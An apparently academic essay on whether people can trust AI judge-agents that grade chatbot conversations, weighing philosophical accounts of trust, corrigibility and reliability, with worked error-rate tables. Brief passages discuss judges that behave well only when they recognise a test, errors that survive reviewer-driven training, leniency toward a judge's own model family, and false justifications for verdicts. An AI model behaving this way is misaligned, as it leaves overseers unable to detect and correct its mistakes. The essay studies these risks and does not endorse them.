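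The climber can trust the rope in this way without being gullible. She may have spent weeks reading about ropes before she stopped asking questions, and a visible cut would make her ask again. She can also ask general questions without losing trust in particular cases. Nguyen imagines Esi, a researcher who studies how memory fails and suspects that her own is no better than other people's. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question what she remembers eating for breakfast.

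Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside the thick ones, but he thinks it also explains much of the trust between people. Another driver once swerved across a narrow highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he thought no less of the average driver's goodwill and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer do so without worrying. It seems natural to say that he had lost trust. If so, accounts based on goodwill leave something out even about trust between people.

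Nguyen also explains why someone might feel betrayed by a rope, or by her own shaking hands. Once people stop questioning a thing, they make it part of how they think and act, so its failure resembles the failure of one of their own faculties. He does not conclude that the rope deserves moral criticism.

The laboratory's staff would trust the judge in this sense if they acted on its list of harmful conversations without asking whether each one belonged there. They could still study the judge's general error rate, as Esi studies memory. It is less clear whether they could reread individual verdicts every week and still count as trusting it. But Nguyen allows trust to come in degrees, and a laboratory that accepts 9,900 verdicts without question and rereads 100 presumably trusts its judge a good deal.

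This perhaps makes a judge-agent too easy to trust. *Trustworthy AI*, a paper that objects to organising AI ethics around that phrase, argues that on one interpretation of trust, cultivating trust in AI systems would be irresponsible because it would encourage negligence about safety. The warning applies to the unquestioning attitude if people adopt it before they have evidence to support it. A beginner can read that modern ropes don't break in standard circumstances, but the laboratory has no similarly reassuring evidence about judges.

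Nguyen's remarks about old ropes help with the case of a judge-agent that edits its own rubric. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what that particular rope has been through, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't tell her that. The judge-agent also has a history. After it has added forty rules, it is no longer quite the judge that the doctors tested, and people may still be in the habit of not questioning it even though their reasons for doing so no longer hold.

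### Simion and Kelp on what an AI is for

Nickel and Nguyen mainly describe the attitude of the person who trusts. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, ask what an AI must be like to deserve trust. In their view, anyone or anything is trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to fulfil its obligations, and the context determines which obligations matter and how strong the disposition must be. An AI's obligations come from its function, just as a heart is supposed to pump blood and malfunctions if it doesn't, so the AI needs no goodwill or good character to be trustworthy.

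An artefact can get a function from its designer's intentions, which Simion and Kelp call a *design function*. It can also get an *etiological function* from the history of its type. People keep making knives because earlier knives cut things, so cutting is a knife's etiological function. Suppose a company deliberately builds a cancer-diagnosis program that cannot recognise the most common tumours. The program works exactly as designed, but nobody would call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp explain that the etiological function prevails when the two conflict. Diagnostic programs exist because they find tumours, so this one fails an obligation that comes with its type.

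Simion and Kelp also use functions to explain why a property belongs on an official checklist. The European Commission's expert group, for example, listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability, but a list alone doesn't explain why it includes some properties and not others. Simion and Kelp would ask what the system is for. A program that scores loan applicants should be explainable, because people who are refused need to know how to improve their chances. Explainability matters less in a diagnostic program, they think, because most patients would gain little understanding from an explanation. By the same reasoning, a judge-agent should explain its verdicts if engineers will use them to repair the chatbot, but perhaps not if the laboratory only needs a count.

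Several philosophers replied to Simion and Kelp in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, grants that functions can create obligations but asks which functions count. YouTube's recommendation system, which has a record of recommending conspiracy theories, exists to keep people watching. If every function counts, the system is fully trustworthy as long as it does that. Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only *representational* functions, which involve getting facts right. But then AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system built to write useful programs, would not qualify as trustworthy either, and Carter doubts that it belongs in the same category as the recommender. Rune Nyrup made a similar criticism and proposed that an AI's obligations should come from the norms that ought to govern its role in a social practice.

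In *Trustworthy AI*, a separate paper that answers their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) count every function and accept the consequences. They say the recommender may be completely trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it with a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, however appalling his conduct. On their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use the recommender, but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

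This reply is consistent, and people often do use "trustworthy" to mean "trustworthy for a certain job". But anyone who uses the account must then find out what the job is and whose interests it serves, which may be hard with judge-agents. Developers may keep using them because they catch harmful behaviour, because they are cheap, or because they approve the developers' models on schedule. If the last reason explains their continued use, leniency is arguably part of their etiological function. A lenient judge would then be trustworthy for its type, even if its designer wanted it to be strict, but the laboratory would be unwise to act on its verdicts.

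Carter's distinction also separates two parts of the judge's work. Simion and Kelp's account works well when the judge checks whether the chatbot recommended ten times the usual dose, because there is a fact to get right, as there is for a program that looks for tumours. But there may be no settled fact for the judge to represent when it adds a rule about sleep aids for children. Its function is then to write good rules, but knowing that doesn't help anyone recognise a good rule.

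Dong-yong Choi objects to deriving obligations from functions. Kelp and Simion reply with the example of a satellite navigation device that nobody ever installs. The device guides no one but violates no obligation, because it ought to guide people only when it is working normally in normal conditions. This reply narrows the obligation, but it doesn't show that the sense in which a heart "should" pump blood is the one that matters to someone deciding whom to trust.

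### Judges as parts of institutions

Another strategy keeps the moral conditions but applies them to a network that includes people as well as the machine. According to Fei Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), trustworthy AI requires reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. The laboratory would then assess the judge, the doctors who check it and the company that sells it together. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every machine in it is reliable and everyone means well. For instance, the judge might be accurate overall and the doctors conscientious, but conversations in a less common language might get poor scrutiny because nobody was assigned to check them.

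In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 AI ethics conference paper, Purves, Sturm and Madock also treat an AI system as spread across an institution. They think earlier accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents or reduce it to reliability. To avoid both, they model trust in AI on trust in institutions. On their account, a trustworthy AI system must be competent at its assigned task, respond to the morally important facts of the situation in which people use it, and provide public evidence of both.

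The account covers less than its title suggests. Purves and colleagues apply it only to systems that inform decisions about whether an individual qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment, and they hold that no other AI system can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Their view would cover a judge-agent whose verdicts lead a company to suspend a user's account, but probably not the laboratory's judge, which sorts a chatbot's conversations. That is odd, since patients could be harmed if the judge sorted those conversations badly.

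The conditions are still useful to the laboratory, especially the one about responding to moral facts, which goes beyond ordinary reliability. A judge that meets it should assess the same advice differently when the patient is a child and age matters. Doctors could test for this by changing only the patient's age in a conversation. A defender of a thick account will say that a change in the verdict isn't yet a response to a *reason*, which was also the difficulty with Jones's condition. The middle way requires no moral agent if the right pattern of verdicts is enough, but it is closer to the thick accounts than it looks if the judge or the institution must also understand why age matters.

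### Is thin trust only reliance?

The main objection to thin accounts is that they describe reliance, not trust. Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that AI systems can be reliable and people can rely on them, but people cannot trust them. The reasoning is that broken trust gives someone a complaint against whoever let her down. Without a moral agent, there is nobody to complain against, and all that remains is her dependence and some fact about her, such as her confidence, her annoyance or her failure to check. She could depend on a chair in all these ways, so on this view thin trust is only reliance in a certain frame of mind, and calling it trust wrongly suggests that the machine owes her something.

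This objection is hard for the reliance-plus-belief account to answer, because people usually have some belief about how the things they rely on will perform. Nguyen has a better answer. He quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust wooden bridges or the churned-up ground beside them. Runners often have to cross such places anyway, so the advice must be to slow down and test each step, not to avoid relying on them. The difference between wary and unwary reliance is real and matters in practice, and it involves no moral agent. Nickel can also answer the objection, since his driver holds the car to a standard that the gambler does not apply to the coin.

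These replies make the thin accounts less plausible when applied to trust between people. According to a well-known story, the citizens of Königsberg could set their routines by the philosopher Immanuel Kant's daily walk. Baier used the example to show that people can rely on someone without trusting him, and it works well because Kant did not owe anyone a walk. Nguyen's account implies that the citizens trusted Kant as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear, which sounds wrong. The philosopher Emma Gordon has described the opposite kind of case, in which someone seems to trust another person while monitoring him. An unquestioning attitude therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of trust that interests Baier. Nguyen does not claim to have described all trust, so this is not a serious problem for his account.

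The objection shows that thin trust leaves out something people value in one another. Most thin theorists would concede this, but thin trust could still be more than reliance.

### Comparing the accounts by four tests

A fairer way to compare accounts of trust is to ask what a concept of trust should do. Philosophers on both sides widely accept that it should separate trust from reliance, explain why people trust and cooperate, fit the emotions people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust.

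Thick and thin accounts both separate trust from reliance, but in different ways. With a thick account, people can tell whether the other party is able to respond to being counted on. Saying "I'm depending on you" to a colleague may change what she does, but saying it to a rope won't. With a thin account such as Nguyen's, people can tell whether they themselves have stopped watching for problems. Either piece of information could help someone manage a risk.

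In terms of *explanatory strength*, thick accounts convincingly explain cooperation between people, who often do what others expect because they want to live up to those expectations. Thin accounts explain less about such cooperation, but they also cover how people extend their abilities with tools. If the laboratory released a dangerous chatbot because its AI judge had rated it safe, an investigator would learn more from finding out that the staff had stopped checking than from asking what they believed about the judge's goodwill.

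Thick accounts fit people's emotional responses better, because betrayal seems to require a betrayer. Thin theorists answer that betrayal is too strong a word for many failures of trust even between people. A teacher whose student misses an online meeting is probably just annoyed, and a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. Perhaps these cases share only the sudden failure of something the person was counting on. Kelp and Simion go further, suggesting that being open to betrayal means being entitled to expect something because a norm requires it, in which case an AI that fails in its function can betray its users. But if betrayal is just surprise or a broken norm, the concept no longer distinguishes a friend who lied from a phone that stopped working, even though only the friend can apologise.

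*Making sense of distrust* is harder for thick accounts than it first appears. If Hawley is right that distrust, like trust, presupposes a commitment, people can't distrust a machine that has none. They can only decline to rely on it. But the laboratory may have to use a judge it doubts, because no doctor has five months to spare. It needs a way to describe using the judge while checking every flag and worrying about the conversations it can't check, and on thin accounts this counts as distrust.

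The loss may go beyond convenience. When large companies supply technology that people can hardly avoid and whose aims they may not share, "I don't trust it" can express a demand as well as a forecast, and designers may respond. Saying that only agents can be distrusted makes the demand harder to state. A thick theorist can reply that people should distrust the company instead, and often they should. But the laboratory's staff may think well of the company and doubt only the latest version of its judge. They can describe those doubts without the word "distrust", so how much they lose under a thick account depends on how much the word adds.

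### How much of the dispute is about a word

Part of the dispute over trust is about how to define the word. Similarly, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto in 2006, astronomers chose it because it fitted their best theories of how planets form, and no fact about Pluto changed. Suppose the laboratory's manager holds a thin account of trust and its senior doctor a thick one. They agree on the judge's error rate, and they agree that nobody has reread 9,500 of the conversations and that nobody can sensibly blame the judge. The manager says that the laboratory trusts the judge, and the doctor says that it relies on the judge. If either adopted the other's word, the laboratory could carry on as before.

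Nguyen accepts that there are two kinds of trust, but many thick theorists object because they want a single line between trust and mere reliance. If there were two kinds, Kant's neighbours would both trust him and merely rely on him. The manager and the doctor could avoid this confusion by saying which kind of trust they mean.

Agreeing on a definition of "trust" would not settle all of the disagreement. Koskinen claims that scientists may depend on unchecked work only when a responsible person can answer for it. This claim can be stated without the word "trust", and anyone who thinks a good record is enough to justify such dependence has to reject it, whatever she calls her own attitude. People who agree on the definition can also disagree about when the laboratory may stop checking.

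### How people use the word

In everyday speech, people freely apply "trust" to things. Nguyen collects examples from earthquake survivors, one of whom wrote of being "betrayed by the ground underneath" her. Kelp and Simion point out that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that most participants in their research did not mind being asked to rate how trustworthy an artificial agent was. Those who thought such ratings made sense were no more likely than the others to consider the agents fully morally responsible. This is some evidence against Ryan's fear that talk of trustworthy AI leads people to shift blame from companies to machines.

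Other research gives more support to his fear. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, Everett, Claessens and colleagues conclude that trust in AI concerns morality as well as performance. If so, many people who call a judge-agent trustworthy may be crediting it with something like good character, which a thin account of trust doesn't require. The review also distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, so a laboratory's use of a judge's verdicts doesn't show that its staff trust the judge, or that they should. Trust also varies with the system and the person, according to the review. In experiments by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, younger adults were more willing than older ones to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous, which suggests one such variation.

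Policymakers have made the term "trustworthy AI" more prominent without clarifying what it means. The European Union built its ethics guidelines around the term before proposing its AI legislation, yet *Keep Trusting* finds no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy.

Even if everyone used the word "trust" in the same way, that would show only what people call trust. A thick theorist can treat talk of trusting a car as a metaphor. It doesn't sound metaphorical to Nguyen, who nevertheless admits that comparing how phrases sound to different people will not settle the matter. The fact that people trust something also does not show that they are right to trust it. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that people seemed more likely to trust an untrustworthy adviser if it was an AI than if it was human.

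Companies can also influence how people use the word "trust." In 2018 Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang advised other practitioners that people would trust an AI more readily at first if it looked like a humanoid or a loyal pet. If popular usage determined what trust requires, the company that sells the laboratory its judge could make the judge more trustworthy by giving it a friendly face, even though the face would not improve its judgments of the 9,500 conversations that no doctor has read.

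## The argument that trust can do its work without moral agency

Koskinen asks what justifies depending on verdicts that nobody has checked or can fully answer for. Thin accounts of trust leave this question open. Ortmann would point to tests of reliability, and Peters to the people who build and control the system.

The *functional argument*, made recently about handing alignment work over to AI, starts from Koskinen's premise that opaque dependence requires trust, and from the further premise that people must trust the judge itself. But on this argument, trust matters because of what it lets people do. If a judge without moral agency can have every property that trust needs to let people do those things, its lack of moral agency is no reason to withhold trust.

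### The argument in steps

The functional argument concerns judges that settle standards as well as test behaviour. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When a judge settles a standard, people have no independent standard with which to compare the result.
2. People who give a judge this work therefore depend on an opaque process that they cannot fully verify.
3. Such dependence is acceptable only if they can trust the judge.
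4. Trust asks of the judge only what trust needs to do its work. The judge's behaviour must be stable and non-arbitrary, and people must be able to find and correct its errors.
5. A judge satisfies this demand if it can handle cases that the rules leave open, behaves predictably in unusual cases, and is corrigible.
6. A system can have all three properties without being a moral agent.
7. So people can trust a judge to settle standards even if it is not a moral agent.

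Verifying that the judge's values are right before giving it any work would require a standard of right values detailed enough to decide cases like the melatonin conversation. A laboratory that already had such a standard would need a judge only to test conversations against it. The laboratory does have a starting point, because its judge learned some principles in training and received a rubric. The judge's task is to refine them.

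The ability to handle open cases makes discretion possible. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who writes about bureaucracies, thinks that officials' moral dispositions shape how they use discretion. An official who cares most about treating everyone alike will apply a rule differently from one who sympathises with the person at the counter. The functional theorist asks only whether a judge can apply an incomplete rule sensibly, not whether it has sympathies. On this view, predictability means that similar cases get similar verdicts, including kinds of cases nobody planned for.

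Corrigibility requires that the judge not resist changes and that the people in charge be able to make them once they find a mistake. That ability depends as much on those people and their tools as on the judge. If a judge behaves well only when it recognises a test, its mistakes may stay hidden, and its willingness to accept correction is then of little use.

The argument leaves open whether any present system meets these conditions, and how anyone would measure discretion.

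### What trust does for people who depend on others

The fourth step relies on a view about what trust does, but the argument does not list trust's functions. The four below are a reconstruction from the work of Hardwig, Wilholt, Frost-Arnold and Koskinen, none of whom presents them as a single list. For each function, an AI judge would need a substitute for whatever moral agency contributes when the trusted party is human.

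Trust lets people accept a result without checking it, as the family doctor does with a potassium level. Moral agency helps here by making people careful when nobody is looking. A technician who spoils a sample at the end of her shift could enter a plausible number without the doctor ever knowing, but she reports the accident because she thinks she ought to.

Trust also covers judgment calls. In Wilholt's account, scientists must decide how many false alarms to risk to miss fewer real cases, and colleagues who use their results cannot review every such choice. Moral agency contributes an understanding of how each kind of error harms people, and enough concern for those people to affect the decision.

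A third function is to *guard against deceit and carelessness*. Here moral agency is part of both the danger and the protection. Frost-Arnold's colleague might steal a draft because she has interests of her own and can hide them, and her honesty protects others from this. A thermometer cannot deceive, so its users don't need it to be honest. A judge-agent falls between the two, because it may have no interests at all but can still write a false account of how it reached a verdict.

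Finally, trust makes *correction and answerability* possible. A researcher who finds that she mislabelled some samples can warn everyone who used them, apologise, and work differently afterwards. She may be the only person able to notice the mistake. Moral agency gives her a reason to come forward and makes it appropriate to blame her if she doesn't. Her colleagues don't also require her to be corrigible in the way a judge must be, because they have no right to alter her mind. Under the functional argument, judges therefore face a stricter requirement than people do in this respect, perhaps because a judge that accepts alteration still cannot answer for what it did, and somebody else must.

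### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if each of the four functions could be served by something other than a moral agent, that wouldn't show that any one such thing could serve all four. An accurate instrument lets people accept results without checking them, and a complaints department can answer for mistakes, but neither can do what the other does.

In people, these abilities often have a common source. A conscientious technician is careful, honest and ready to admit mistakes for much the same reason, so evidence of one trait is some evidence of the others. An AI judge may have one of these properties without the others. The properties may also conflict, because each correction changes the judge, so earlier evidence of its predictability comes from a slightly different system. The laboratory would need separate evidence for each function, and would need to renew it after corrections.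 Trusting a judge without moral agency therefore takes more work, but that doesn't show it is a mistake.

There is also a difference between enabling cooperation, as trust does, and being trustworthy. *The Conditions of Trust* (Pope 2024) quotes Aesop's fable of an eagle who proposes an alliance to a lion. The lion doesn't trust the eagle, who could fly away from the bargain whenever he liked, so he asks for a surety. The surety would let the lion cooperate safely, but it would give him no more reason to think well of the eagle.

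The three conditions may be a surety of this kind. In 1994 Toshio and Midori Yamagishi distinguished trust from *assurance*, which is confidence that the other party's incentives will lead it to cooperate. A laboratory that can inspect, correct and replace its judge has something close to assurance. This assurance does not extend to cases where the judge uses discretion, because the laboratory has not specified what the judge should do in them.

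This creates a problem for the step from Koskinen's premise to the three conditions. Her reasons for saying that dependence requires trust are reasons for requiring thick trust, which exists between people who can hold one another responsible. A functional theorist cannot adopt that premise, replace thick trust with something weaker, and assume that the premise is still satisfied. The theorist can repair the argument by saying that opaque dependence is acceptable only if something serves the function that trust serves among scientists. The argument then no longer depends on whether the replacement counts as trust. Koskinen could still reject it, but she would have to identify some part of that function that the replacement does not serve.

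Pope's own account also starts from the function of trust. He holds that trust comes in many forms, all of which share a disposition to rely on others, which helps people cooperate. He concludes that people can trust AI and that the more pressing question is whether they should. He acknowledges that his account describes trust but gives limited guidance on when trust is appropriate. He counts even abusive forms of trust as trust.

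That limitation affects functional arguments generally. A fraud victim relies wholeheartedly on the fraudster, so her trust performs its function in Pope's sense even though she loses her savings. Functional theorists therefore have to describe the functions as successes. The verdicts that the laboratory accepts without checking must usually be right. For judgment calls, a functional theorist needs some view of what a good call is, which a list of functions does not supply.

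### Respect and recognition

Some philosophers would object that any list of trust's functions leaves out what matters most. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws on relational ethics, which treats trust as accepted vulnerability that is grounded in moral relationships and cannot be reduced to calculated risk. On this view, listing what trust does is like describing a friendship by listing the favours the friends do for each other. The list omits that each recognises the other as someone whose claims count. A judge-agent without moral agency cannot recognise anyone in this way.

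The paper proposes treating trust in AI as trust in the relationships it mediates between users and the people who build, deploy and regulate it. It also points out that many users have little choice or recourse. Asking them to trust a system may place a moral demand on the people most exposed to harm without committing the powerful to anything.

How serious the omission is depends on who is trusting the judge. The laboratory wants to know which conversations were harmful, and it loses nothing if the judge doesn't respect it. But a patient who complains that the chatbot hurt her may be owed a hearing by someone who can understand what happened to her. A one-line verdict that the chatbot did not hurt her wouldn't provide that, even if it were correct. The four functions therefore seem adequate for deciding whether to accept verdicts, but not whether a judge may be the only one to hear a complaint.

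### A moral task without moral capacities

An AI judge might be able to apply the word "harmful" well without understanding why harm matters, even though the word is partly a moral one. People can sometimes do a task without the capacity that others use for it. A colour-blind shop assistant can sort tins of paint by reading the labels. If a tin has no label, she can still sort it correctly with an instrument that measures the light reflected by the paint, although she doesn't see the colours as her customers do.

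A judge-agent that learned from human verdicts may only be matching those verdicts, in which case it will fail on kinds of advice that nobody has assessed. Or it may have learned to detect what makes advice harmful, and then it could judge new cases well without caring about patients. The laboratory can investigate this by giving the judge unfamiliar conversations on which doctors agree. The comparison with paint fails when doctors disagree, because physics determines what the instrument should read, but nothing similar determines what counts as harm.

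One medical test shows how badly an AI judge can misread a word like "harm". *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses IatroBench, in which six models each answered 60 clinical scenarios ten times, producing 3,600 responses. The people in the scenarios had already tried the ordinary routes to a doctor or could not use them. The assessment covered harm from dangerous advice and harm from omission, meaning that the model withheld help the person needed. Of the responses that a physician rated as harmful, a standard AI judge gave 73% a score of zero for harm from omission. Their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.045 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

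In a separate comparison using 22 of the scenarios, models gave fuller guidance when the question seemed to come from a physician than when a patient asked about the same clinical facts. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem received a general referral.

These results don't prove that the judge failed because it lacked moral capacities. A human grader who thought only about dangerous advice might have made the same mistake, and a better rubric might prevent it. Still, someone who cared about the patient would probably have asked what she should do after the chatbot sent her to a doctor she couldn't reach. The laboratory's judge could make the same mistake because its new rule about sleep aids requires only a mention of a doctor. A chatbot could satisfy that rule by answering every worried parent with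 only a referral.

### Whether the three conditions are enough

The functional argument includes the claim that the three conditions are sufficient for trust, but does not yet prove it. A judge could decide open cases, decide them the same way every time, accept every correction, and still treat useless referrals as harmless. If nobody notices this mistake, the judge will keep making it. The theorist can say that people *could* correct the judge, but this is little help to the patients in the meantime.

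The judge lacks competence. The theorist could build competence into the first condition by saying that a judge "handles" open cases only if it handles them well. That answers the example, but the account then depends mostly on the first condition. That condition is also the hardest of the three to test, because doctors may not agree on what handling a case well involves.

UK AISI gives reasons to expect that some errors will escape notice even if an AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. Alignment research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train AI agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. These mistakes may not resemble human errors, and systems that share training data may make the same mistakes.

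For example, suppose a judge makes 100 mistakes, of which doctors would recognise 80. The developer retrains it to correct every mistake the doctors find, until they find no more. The judge is much better than before, but it still makes the 20 mistakes that the doctors can't recognise, so it now appears to them to make none.

The first step of the argument is also in tension with its reliance on corrigibility. If people have no independent standard for the judge's interpretations, it is hard to see how they could tell that one is mistaken. They can often recognise a bad verdict without being able to write a good rule, which partly answers the problem. Doctors who disagree about the definition of harmful advice may all agree that sending a patient to a closed clinic did not help, and they can correct the judge in cases like that. In cases that divide them, they can still change the judge's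 verdicts but may have no agreed reason to call the change a correction.

Whether the conditions suffice also depends on how much people delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a balance between an agent's values, its accuracy and its *reach* (the actions available to it). Trusting an agent with any problem at all requires nearly perfect agreement in values and complete trust in its beliefs, but delegating a particular task can be the best choice even when values differ significantly, because the agent's greater accuracy may make up for the difference.

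Suppose 100 of the laboratory's 10,000 conversations are harmful, and one doctor has a week to look for them. At five minutes each, she can read about 480, and a random selection of that size would include about five harmful ones. The judge misses ten harmful conversations about sleep aids because its standard for them is looser than the laboratory's, but it finds 80 of the other 90, so the laboratory would do better to use it. If the laboratory then let the same judge decide whether to release a chatbot for children, the looser standard on sleep aids could matter more than the judge's success in finding the other 80. The three conditions include neither accuracy nor reach, and a judge could meet all three equally well in both jobs.

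### Rival conditions for depending on AI

Other writers have proposed conditions for depending on AI that also don't require it to be a moral agent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour. An AI should meet agreed thresholds of competence in each field before it is widely deployed. Falsifiability means, among other things, that an AI can state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

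The laboratory could then test the judge's explanations. When the judge flags the melatonin reply, its explanation should include what would have changed the verdict, such as advice to see a doctor. Someone can add that advice to the transcript and run the judge again. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation was wrong. This requirement gives people a way to look for errors, which goes further than corrigibility's requirement that they can find and repair them.

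Karnatak and colleagues expressly avoid attributing beliefs, intentions or moral agency to language models. They assume a basic level of accuracy and add three conditions:

- *Epistemic humility*: the system makes the limits of its competence clear in a way that users can act on.
- *Epistemic access*: users can inspect and contest the basis of an output.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice*: the system does not discount what people know because of who they are.

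Strength in one condition cannot make up for failure in another, so an average score could hide a serious fault.

A judge-agent has to remain humble when questioned. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, it said they were. Asking a judge-agent whether it is sure may therefore add nothing to the original verdict. Access is also harder to provide than it looks. Karnatak and colleagues cite an evaluation in which legal research tools gave invented or unsupported claims in response to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited real sources that did not support the claim. Similarly, a judge could quote a real clause of the rubric that doesn't justify its verdict.

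In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) recommends that people defer by default to an AI that is more reliable than they are. They should reconsider when the question falls outside the system's tested field, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have a reason that the system plausibly missed. Lange rejects the view that people should replace their own reasons with the AI's output to keep their weaker judgment from making them less accurate. One of his reasons is that AI systems lack the hesitation and other signs by which people notice that an expert may be wrong. He places no moral condition on the AI, and human users keep the final responsibility for what they believe.

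If a laboratory finds that an AI judge is lenient toward its own model family, that is evidence of bias, and the laboratory should reconsider its deference at once. But Lange's last ground and the ability to contest an output both depend on someone looking at the conversation. Both accounts suit a doctor who reads a single verdict better than they suit a laboratory that accepts 9,500 unread.

The table sets the four lists beside the functions of trust.

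| What trust does | Functional argument | *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* | Karnatak and colleagues | Lange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits acceptance without checking | Predictability | Demonstrated competence | Accuracy, with clear limits | Reliability in a tested field |
| Covers judgment calls | Ability to handle open cases | Telling fact from opinion; alignment with human goals for knowledge | Taking users' knowledge seriously | Users weigh reasons the AI missed |
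| Guards against deceit and carelessness | No separate condition | Truthfulness and humility in behaviour | Humility that survives questioning | Users reconsider if they find bias or recurring errors |
| Makes correction and answerability possible | Corrigibility | Falsifiability; institutions for redress | Ability to inspect and contest | Human oversight and responsibility |

All four lists include some way to find errors, and none requires the AI to bear moral responsibility. They differ most in how they treat deceit and carelessness. The functional argument's three conditions neither include honesty nor guarantee it. A judge could predictably give false reasons for its verdicts and still accept correction whenever someone caught it.

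*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* fills this gap with virtue, which it treats only as a pattern of behaviour. It argues that an AI that reliably acts truthfully and admits its limits serves the same function as an honest person, "regardless of their internal states". Karnatak and colleagues bring back something like Baier's goodwill. They draw on her work, among others, to argue that a trustworthy source responds to its audience's needs and vulnerabilities, and they turn this into requirements on what a system does for its users. Lange places the demands on the user, who has to keep enough expertise to notice when the AI is wrong.

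A thick theorist will reply that behaving honestly is not the same as being honest. An honest technician reports a spoiled sample even when a false number would be easier and nobody would find out, whereas tests show only how a judge behaves in conditions the testers thought of. This is a good reason to doubt a judge that has only passed tests, but the doubt is about predicting its behaviour. The technician's character matters to the doctor partly because it helps the doctor predict what the technician will do unobserved. If the laboratory had equally good evidence about its judge's unobserved behaviour, it could accept the judge's verdicts without requiring the judge to have an honest character. Without that evidence, adding honesty to the list of requirements would not help the laboratory tell whether the judge met them.

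## Accepting verdicts without checking each one

A family doctor who changes a patient's medicine because of a potassium test usually knows nothing about the technician's character, but she knows that the hospital laboratory has rarely been wrong and that inspectors visit it. If that is enough for her, a good record may also be enough for someone who accepts verdicts from a judge-agent. A judge that is not a moral agent has no conscience to make it careful, so people who trust it have to rely more on its record.

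### What a good record justifies

Durán and Formanek, whose defence of opaque simulations did not satisfy Koskinen, call their position *computational reliabilism*. *Grounds for trust* (2019) sets it out, adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán extends the position to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). On his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it, meaning one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time, so nobody has to trace how the system arrived at the output.

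People still need some way to tell which systems are reliable. Durán proposes *reliability indicators* of three types: the system's technical performance, the scientific practice in which people build and use it, and the ways a research community establishes reliability. He thinks accuracy alone is a poor guide, citing a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016. They trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still counts it as unreliable. Ptolemy's astronomy likewise predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they move.

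A judge that flagged every mention of a dose could have the same fault, if most of the harmful conversations in the test sample involved doses. Durán's other indicators guard against this, because an expert who knew how the sample was put together would ask what else it contained. But these indicators also bring his view closer to Koskinen's, since anyone who accepts the system's outputs then depends on those experts too.

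Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, raises a doubt about relying on past success. Developers normally test a deep learning model on new examples from the same source as its training data. Training can produce many models that do equally well on such a test but behave very differently in use. Unusual cases make this worse because, in many fields, each kind is rare but there are a great many kinds, so even a large test set covers only some of them. Because the models are opaque, nobody can inspect them to find out which one will handle the rest.

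Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their telescopes magnified, but this opacity did not cause the same problem, because a physical process connected the lens to the image and worked the same way every night. A computer simulation may run too fast for anyone to follow, but people can defend the equations and methods behind it. Duede finds neither kind of support for deep learning. He thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on it, but that test scores alone don't justify them, and that philosophers have yet to describe properly what does.

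His doubt has less force when the test sample comes from the cases being judged. If doctors draw a random sample of the laboratory's 10,000 conversations, the judge's error rate on the sample is a fair estimate of its error rate on all of them, no matter how opaque the judge is. The doubt returns when the laboratory uses the same judge on next month's conversations or on a new version of the chatbot.

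### Working through 10,000 conversations

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 conversations are harmful. The judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or 27%. The judge makes few mistakes of either kind, but harmless conversations are so common that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the harmful ones. If 2,000 conversations had been harmful instead of 200, the same judge would have raised 2,200 flags, and 82% would have been right. So a laboratory can't use the judge's results from somewhere else to decide how far to believe a flag, unless harm was about equally common there.

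The judge's overall accuracy is even less informative. It gets 9,490 conversations right, about 95%, but a judge that never flagged anything would get 9,800 right.

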